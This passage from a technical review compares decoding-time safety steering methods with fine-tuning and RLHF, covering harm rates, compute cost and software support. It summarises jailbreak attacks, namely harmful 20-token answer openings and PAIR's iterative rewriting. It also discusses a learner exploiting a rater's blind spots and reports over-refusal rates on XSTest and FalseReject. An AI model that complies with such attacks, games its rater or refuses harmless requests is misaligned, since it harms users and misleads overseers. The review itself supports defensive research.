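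Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the value function's training data and judged the final responses, so its errors could go unnoticed. The researchers did agree with it on 91.4% of the 280 examples they checked. Filtering improved some responses and worsened others. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unfiltered model moved on to planning a theft, while the filtered model moved on to appraising jewellery. When a user asked how to make a pipe for crack cocaine, the unfiltered model discouraged the idea, while the filtered model began to describe how people make such pipes.

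### Borrowing caution from a small model

Einbinder and colleagues' value function reads the internal states of the model it steers, so each new model needs its own. Wang and colleagues instead take a small model with the safety property they want and use it to steer larger ones. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to recover from harmful openings. At each step they combine its prediction with the large model's:

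large model's probability + s × (small model's probability − large model's probability)

The strength s had to depend on the situation. A fixed s high enough to stop harmful answers also damaged the large model's arithmetic, because TinyLlama is very poor at arithmetic.

SSD gets the necessary signal from speculative sampling, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens and the large model check them in one pass. On a harmless request the two models mostly agree, so the sampler accepts most of the drafted tokens. Under attack the small model tends to refuse while the large one complies, and the acceptance rate drops. SSD then raises s from 0.3 to 0.8 for the Llama models and allows tokens that only the small model ranks highly.

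Wang and colleagues compared SSD with fine-tuning the large model itself to recover from harmful openings. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, as judged by another language model, after the attacker has supplied 20 tokens of the answer. The last column scores solutions to GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, by how many words they share with the reference solutions.

| Model and method | Harmful responses | Arithmetic score |
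|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B chat** | 34.2 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| SSD | 5.8 | 13.7 |
| **Vicuna 7B** | 68.8 | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 26.7 | 11.0 |
| SSD | 10.3 | 22.4 |
| **Llama 2 13B chat** | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| SSD | 5.5 | 26.5 |

SSD nearly matched fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B and beat it on Vicuna, a chatbot with weaker safety training. It also preserved more of both models' arithmetic ability than fine-tuning did. Llama 2 13B was not fine-tuned for comparison, and its arithmetic score fell the most under SSD, by nearly 6 points.

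SSD hardly increased needless refusals. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 20.0% of the time without steering, 20.8% with SSD and 29.6% after fine-tuning. A cruder count based on set phrases gave 26.8%, 30.4% and 49.2% respectively.

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran SSD themselves in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* and got worse results than Wang and colleagues had reported. With a 20-token harmful opening, Vicuna still gave harmful responses 32.1% of the time, about three times the earlier rate.

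Like some other methods, NGSD uses a small safety-trained model to guide a large one, but it lets the small model intervene less often. Before answering, the large model rates the risk of the request, and this rating sets the small model's weight at 0.1 or 0.9 for the whole response. For each token, NGSD measures how much the two models' predictions differ, from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for no overlap. It adds this difference to a running total that partly decays at every step, like the charge in a simple model of a nerve cell. When the total reaches a threshold, the small model influences one token and the total resets.

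Suppose the total halves at each step before the new difference is added, and the threshold is 1. A steady difference of 0.4 never triggers the small model, because the total levels off at 0.8. A steady difference of 0.7 triggers it at the second step, when the total reaches 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05.

The next table gives percentages without and with NGSD. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the attack succeeds or the model stops. FalseReject consists of harmless requests that look malicious.

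| Test | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful after a 20-token opening | 67.3 → 3.9 | 49.4 → 3.6 | 2.7 → 1.2 |
| Harmful under PAIR | 76 → 6 | 10 → 2 | 26 → 8 |
| Correct on GSM8K | 21.5 → 17.8 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 93.2 → 93.3 |
| Errors on XSTest | 14.0 → 18.2 | 15.6 → 21.8 | 13.6 → 15.8 |
| Score on FalseReject (higher is better) | 79.2 → 65.0 | 22.0 → 16.5 | 60.0 → 45.1 |

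Shen and colleagues write that NGSD makes Vicuna and Llama safer without increasing false refusals, but in their results all three models scored worse on both refusal tests. Qwen3 lost about as much as Vicuna on FalseReject, although it had much less safety to gain because it already resisted most of the attacks.

### Computation, usefulness and transfer

Shen and colleagues criticise earlier decoding-time safety methods for adding computation, reducing usefulness and transferring poorly between models. The first criticism does not apply to every method. SSD cut the time per token by 8% to 29%, although speculative sampling saves time even without a safety component. NGSD was slightly faster than SSD in a small test, but it still runs both models at every token, even when the small one does not intervene.

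The loss of usefulness is better established. It appears in the arithmetic scores and refusal rates of both methods, including the one Shen and colleagues designed to avoid it.

Transfer is limited partly because the two models must share a vocabulary. Shen and colleagues trained a separate small model for each model family. Even with a shared vocabulary, Wang and colleagues found that SSD protected Vicuna against other attacks slightly less well than some competing defenses did, perhaps because TinyLlama's conversational style differs from Vicuna's.

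Methods without a second steering model can also give uneven results. *SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2025) uses a form of classifier-free guidance in which the prompt is an instruction to behave well. An outside model, GPT-4.1, scores a first draft out of 100, and the guidance strength γ rises above 1 as that score falls. GPT-4.1 also judged the results. Across eight open models and two prompt sets, SDA's responses won on harmlessness more often than the original models' did, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. But on one of the sets, HarmfulQA, the margin was +25.0 for Vicuna 13B and −8.6 for Vicuna 7B. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the margin fell from +21.1 to −0.7 once Xia and Deng excluded unreadable responses.

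### A direct comparison with reinforcement learning

The fine-tuned models in Wang and colleagues' tests learned from examples, so those results do not compare steering with reinforcement learning. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, made that comparison. They started from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B after supervised fine-tuning alone, and trained one scorer for helpfulness and another for harm on BeaverTails. Their steering methods then favoured responses with a high combined score:

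helpfulness − penalty × harm

Suppose a risky answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 4 for harm, and a cautious one scores 3 and 0. Each answer's total is its helpfulness minus the penalty times its harm. With a penalty of 0.4, the risky answer ranks higher, with a total of 3.4 against 3. Raising the penalty to 0.6 lowers its total to 2.6, so the cautious answer ranks higher. Developers usually choose the penalty by hand. Chittepu and colleagues instead use sampled responses to a small set of prompts to search for the smallest penalty that keeps average harm within a set limit. The search is quick because average harm in the tilted distribution never rises as the penalty grows. For Llama, the search gave a penalty of 0.6.

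The calculation applies to whole responses, so it is only a rule of thumb for methods that steer each token. A limit on the average can also hide rare but severe failures, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge.

They compared the steering methods with Safe RLHF, which applies the same kind of limit during reinforcement learning, and with SafeDPO, which trains directly on preferences. On 1,024 test prompts, with separate reward and cost models as judges, Safe RLHF gave the Llama model the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N, the best steering method, was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. ARGS, PARGS and Controlled Decoding's CD-Q made responses less harmful but also less helpful than the starting model's.

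GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, also ranked Safe RLHF first and put best-of-N level with SafeDPO. It rated CD-Q much higher than the first judges had. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so they may reflect general quality. Both language models are small, and Chittepu and colleagues had to write their own version of CD-Q, so the ranking might differ with other models or another implementation.

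Selection can also add to safety training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports over 90% safe responses when it picks the best of ten from a model already fine-tuned for safety, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The paper attributes part of the method's promise to that fine-tuning, which makes it likely that at least one of the ten is safe.

### Could steering replace reinforcement learning?

The safety case for replacing fine-tuning starts from a criticism of reinforcement learning. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a forum post, argues that reinforcement learning sets a learner against a rater. The learner will find any behaviour that the rater overvalues, so a reliable rater would have to be much more capable than the learner. The post concludes that nobody can build such a rater for the most capable models.

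Decoding-time control leaves a model's weights frozen, so the model can't learn to exploit a rater. Suppose 16% of a model's responses to some set of prompts are harmful and a classifier catches 95% of those. If the sampler discards every response the classifier catches, just under 1% of the remaining responses are harmful. Reinforcement learning against the same classifier could make the kind of harmful response it misses common, if that kind also scored well for helpfulness.

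This advantage shrinks when the sampler searches hard for a high score, as best-of-N does when N is large. Attackers can also search, by rewording a request until one version gets through. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, lists weakness against attackers who adapt among the field's open problems. Even a formal guarantee depends on a good score. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) presents a method that is safe with a probability approaching one, but such a guarantee can only cover harm that the method's cost function detects.

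Steering is easier to revise than safety training. According to the preprint, safety training is hard to change after a model's release, while safety policies and legal requirements keep changing. A developer can adjust a filter's threshold without retraining the model, and can withdraw a guide that causes problems. The developer can also record every token that the guide blocks, although the record would not explain why a neural network blocked them.

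But a guide still has to judge text from a stronger model. TinyLlama could learn when to refuse, but a model that struggles with school arithmetic is unlikely to detect a subtle flaw in a program or a plan whose harm comes much later. The forum post's objection to raters therefore applies to guides too. A frozen model won't drift towards the guide's blind spots, but it may already write things that the guide can't assess. One commenter on the post asks how a harm classifier would treat a plan nobody had thought of before. The post's author suggests training models to treat very unfamiliar actions as harmful by default, which would also block some useful new ideas.

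The post favours combining decoding-time control with conditional training from the start, as Korbak and colleagues did with control tokens. Commenters doubt this would be enough. One argues that examples chosen because people like them could teach flattery, just as human ratings do. Another expects that very capable systems will need reinforcement learning to acquire their abilities, whatever developers use for safety.

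Steering also does not change how the model behaves without it. Without NGSD, Vicuna again gives harmful responses to 67% of the attacks with a 20-token opening, whereas safety training stays in the weights wherever the model runs. Whoever controls decoding can also weaken the effect of a model's safety training, which matters especially for open-weight models.

Developers seldom have to choose between decoding-time control and fine-tuning. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that models meant for the public have usually been trained with some combination of instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO. Llama 2 chat, for example, had already been trained with reinforcement learning when Wang and colleagues steered it, so their results show what steering adds to that training.

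Results on Vicuna offer some evidence that steering can make up for weak safety training. With NGSD, Vicuna gave harmful responses to a 20-token opening 3.9% of the time, close to Llama 3.1's 3.6%. That result covers only one kind of attack, and the small model used for steering had itself needed safety training. Chittepu and colleagues tested more directly whether steering can replace fine-tuning, because their models had no preference training before steering. In their experiment, reinforcement learning gave a better balance than steering.

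## Computation, access and adoption

A developer fine-tunes a model once, before anyone uses it, whereas decoding-time control adds computation to every token the model generates. The amount added varies widely between methods. Decoding-time control also requires a level of access to the model that many users don't have.

### Cost per token

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the compute a method needs depends mainly on the total size of the networks it runs. Rashid's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (2026), which includes the work on PARGS, uses this rule to estimate the compute needed for reward guidance. The table applies the rule to the main families of methods, counting ordinary sampling from the steered model as 1.

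| Method | Work for each token of the response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Two passes of the same model | 2 |
| Logit difference, 7B pair steering a 70B model | One pass of each of three models | 1.2 |
| Value guidance, ten candidates, full-size scorer | One pass of the model, ten of the scorer | 11 |
| Value guidance, ten candidates, scorer a twentieth the size | The same | 1.5 |
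| Value guidance, full-size scorer that rates the whole vocabulary at once | One pass of each | 2 |
| Best-of-10 | Ten passes of the model | 10, plus scoring |

The added computation depends as much on the helper model's size relative to the main model as on the method. The PARGS scorer, with about 300 million parameters, added 47% to the computation for Llama 2 7B but 430% for the much smaller GPT-2 Large. At the response lengths of MATH500, power sampling requires nearly as much computation as best-of-10.

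### Memory and delay

A language model caches intermediate results for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. For Llama 2 7B, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token at the usual 16-bit precision, though many newer models need less. A prompt of 1,500 tokens and a response of 500 therefore take about 1 GB. Guidance with an empty negative prompt needs a second cache for the response alone, which adds about a quarter of a gigabyte. If the negative prompt is as long as the main one, the total cache size doubles. Best-of-10 can share the prompt's cache between its responses, but still needs about 3.4 GB in total.

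Methods that use logit differences also need memory for the weights of the extra models. A 70B model takes 140 GB at 16-bit precision, and a pair of 7B models adds 28 GB.

How much guidance slows generation depends on how busy the hardware is. To produce a token, a GPU fetches all of the model's weights from memory, and with only one user this takes longer than the arithmetic. Batching lets one fetch serve several texts at once. Guidance can run its two passes as a batch of two and produce each token almost as quickly as generation without guidance, if the GPU has spare capacity. On a busy server, other users' requests would have filled that capacity, so guidance roughly halves the number of people the server can handle.

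Batching helps best-of-N in the same way, although the user still sees no text until the responses are finished. With three models, the small pair can run on separate GPUs alongside the large one, but the sampler can't choose a token until all three have finished.

### Calling the scorer less often

Like GenARM, Rashid's faster method, FaRMA, scores the whole vocabulary in one pass instead of calling the scorer separately for every candidate token, as ARGS and PARGS do.

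The next table compares these methods when Llama 3.2 1B Instruct summarizes Reddit posts. CARDS samples short segments until it accepts one. A separate reward model scored the summaries.

| Method | Model calls per summary | Scorer calls per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | not given | 0 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
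| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 31 | 1.56 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| DPO | not given | 0 | 2 | 2.08 |
| PPO | not given | 0 | 2 | 2.05 |

FaRMA took about a sixth as long as the older tokenwise methods and matched both kinds of fine-tuning on reward. In dialogue, using a scorer with 400 million parameters instead of 2.8 billion cut the time for 50 responses from 5 minutes to 2, the same as ordinary sampling to the nearest minute. The reward fell from 1.80 to 1.49 but stayed above the 1.18 reached without steering. On general instructions with a 7B model, PARGS scored slightly higher than FaRMA but took almost five times as long. Rashid did not compare FaRMA with GenARM, so the results don't show which of the two single-pass scorers is better.

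FaRMA also trains the scorer to predict the highest reward that any continuation of an unfinished text could earn, rather than the average reward if the reference model finishes the text. Rashid proves that a scorer that predicts this maximum exactly never rates an opening of the best response below any other text.

That guarantee is less useful than it sounds because the rule, taken literally, would give almost every opening the same value and so provide almost no guidance. For example, "The soup was cold" can still begin an enthusiastic review if the next words are "but the waiter replaced it at once". Rashid criticises Controlled Decoding for undervaluing openings that the reference model usually finishes badly, but the reference model will write most of the rest of the text. FaRMA's good results probably depend on its scorer only approximating the rule.

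### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Leaving most tokens unsteered also saves computation. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the entropy of the model's prediction at each step. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, a value model scores the ten most probable tokens and shifts their probabilities. Otherwise the model samples as usual. Selective classifier-free guidance also relies on entropy.

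Using entropy to choose which tokens to steer worked better than choosing them at random, by position or by how far back the model's attention reached. Results were usually best when the method steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering more could make them worse. GPT-4o scored answers to 100 general requests on a scale of 1 to 10. The untuned Qwen3-4B averaged 7.69 with sparse steering and 7.18 with steering at every token, compared with 7.62 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Sparse steering raised the untuned Llama-3.2-3B's average from 3.99 to 6.25, still well below the 7.37 of Meta's tuned version. Hu and colleagues attribute this gap to the untuned Llama's repetitive writing, which steering couldn't fully correct.

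With a full-size value model, steering 20% of tokens takes 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, compared with 11 times for steering every token. Hu and colleagues estimate about 2 times for the 20% case because they leave out the language model's own pass. They report that steering 20% of tokens matches the quality of best-of-8 with a quarter of the computation, but this rough estimate also omits the computation needed to score the eight responses. The value model must also eventually process the tokens it skipped, though it can process a run of them in one pass.

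Researchers timed best-of-N with and without sparse steering on one H200 GPU, at matched quality. Steering improves each response, so best-of-N needs fewer responses to reach the same quality.

| Model | Best-of-N | Best-of-N with sparse steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.5 s, 4.2 GB | 10.7 s, 8.9 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4 s, 8.6 GB | 9.1 s, 19.7 GB |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.5 s, 7.0 GB | 2.7 s, 14.6 GB |

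Memory use roughly doubled because the GPU also had to hold the value model. The speedup, 5.5 to 18.9 times, was larger than the three- to sixfold reduction in forward passes. The tests used a batch size of 1, which would put best-of-N at a disadvantage if its responses were generated one after another. The speedup would probably be smaller on a server that generated them together.

Entropy is also an imperfect guide to which tokens matter, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that starts a harmful answer with high confidence has low entropy, so the method could miss the point where steering would help most.

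For methods that subtract a small model's predictions, Wang and colleagues point to speculative contrastive decoding, which reuses the small model's predictions from speculative sampling for the subtraction.

### When training becomes cheaper

The break-even point is the amount of text at which the extra cost of steering equals the cost of training:

break-even tokens = cost of training / extra cost per token

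Suppose, for illustration, that fine-tuning a model costs $5,000 and ordinary generation costs $0.50 per million tokens. Classifier-free guidance doubles the cost of generation, adding $0.50 per million tokens, so fine-tuning becomes cheaper after 10 billion tokens.

An office tool that writes 1,000 answers a day, each 500 tokens long, would take about 55 years to reach the break-even point of 10 billion tokens, while a chatbot that writes a million such answers a day would reach it in 20 days. If the small tuned model already exists, using a logit difference that adds only 20% to the cost would move the break-even point to 50 billion tokens.

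The cost comparison depends as much on the number of goals as on the number of tokens generated. If 100 customers each want different behaviour, training 100 models costs $500,000, and each model has to produce 10 billion tokens to recover the cost of its training. If requirements change every month, each model has to produce that many tokens within the month. A developer with one stable goal can also train the model on its own guided output and avoid the second pass.

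Rashid's measurements allow a similar calculation for a small model. On one A100 GPU, training FaRMA's scorer for summarization took 82 minutes and 8 GB of memory. DPO took 254 minutes and 28 GB, and PPO took 238 minutes and 30 GB. FaRMA saves 172 minutes of training compared with DPO, but takes 3 minutes longer to generate every 100 summaries. If generation ran on the same kind of GPU, DPO takes less total GPU time after about 5,700 summaries, or 300,000 tokens. Because the generation times are rounded to whole minutes, the true number could be between about 4,300 and 8,600 summaries.

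This is far below 10 billion tokens because training took only three hours on one GPU, which costs a few dollars rather than thousands. For a model this small, steering's lower memory requirement may be a better reason to choose it than the time saved.

### Access to the model's probabilities

Guidance, logit differences and value functions need the probabilities of the possible next tokens and a way to change which one the model writes; best-of-N does not. Developers who run open-weight models on their own hardware have both. Commercial interfaces commonly offer greedy decoding, as Wang and colleagues note, but these methods need more than a choice of sampling settings.

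Partial access can be enough in principle. If an online service returns the 20 most probable next tokens with their probabilities and will continue a partly written answer, a user could apply classifier-free guidance from outside by sending two requests for every token, one with the prompt and one without. A 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would take 1,000 requests. Because each request has to resend the text so far, the service would process about 750,000 input tokens instead of 1,000, unless it could reuse its work between requests.

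The short list also omits some of the most important tokens. A token that the prompt makes much more likely may be in the top 20 with the prompt but far outside it without. The user then knows only that the token's unprompted probability is lower than that of the twentieth token, and can't calculate the ratio of prompted to unprompted probability that guidance depends on.

A method that adds two models' logits needs the models to share a vocabulary, but a scorer that reads text can steer a model with a different one. In Rashid's PARGS experiments, the same scorer steered both GPT-2 and Llama 2, although all three models tokenize text differently. FaRMA and GenARM are faster, but their scores must line up with the steered model's vocabulary.

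### Support in software

Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library, includes classifier-free guidance as a standard setting. *Generation*, Hugging Face's documentation for the library's fifth version, says that a guidance scale above 1 turns it on and that higher values usually reduce quality.

*Classifier-Free Guidance for LLMs Performance Enhancing* (Roman S, 2024) describes the component that Hugging Face's library uses to guide text generation, which accepts an empty or negative prompt. The component's name includes the word "Unbatched", which indicates that it runs the two passes separately. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documents another component that takes both predictions from a single batch, but it works only with the music generator MusicGen. Developers who turn on guidance for text may therefore not get the speed that batching allows.

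The library can also return the logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, and developers can change them before sampling through a general mechanism called the logits processor. This lets them add a logit difference or a value function without rewriting the generation software. For best-of-N, one setting produces several independent responses to a prompt, which the developer can then score with a reward model.

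Sanchez and colleagues reported in 2024 that llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, had also incorporated their version of guidance. Libraries don't always keep such features. According to a forum thread, *Num_beam_groups removed in V5?*, version 5 of Transformers moved a variant of beam search from the main library to an add-on. Classifier-free guidance stayed in the main library, but that alone doesn't show that many people use it for text.

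### How widely developers use guidance

Developers routinely use some decoding-time controls, the most familiar being temperature and top-p sampling. Many also constrain the format of a response. To make a model produce valid JSON, a program can give zero probability to any token that would break the format. The Transformers library has similar settings for banning particular words, and it can add a watermark by slightly favouring a random set of tokens. These controls apply fixed rules to the logits, so they do not require a second forward pass or a judgement about whether a response is helpful or safe.

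There is less evidence about the adoption of guidance itself. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* states in its background discussion that classifier-free guidance is not widely adopted for language models, but this claim is not based on a survey of developers. The paper adds that models that also take images don't usually use guidance, because it doesn't reliably improve their results. A company that runs its own model has full access to the logits and could use guidance without its customers being able to tell.

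But the remark is consistent with the costs and with Mu and colleagues' finding that guidance adds little after fine-tuning. With guidance, a company with millions of users would pay for a second pass on every answer. If it fine-tuned the model instead, the savings could cover the cost of the training run within weeks.
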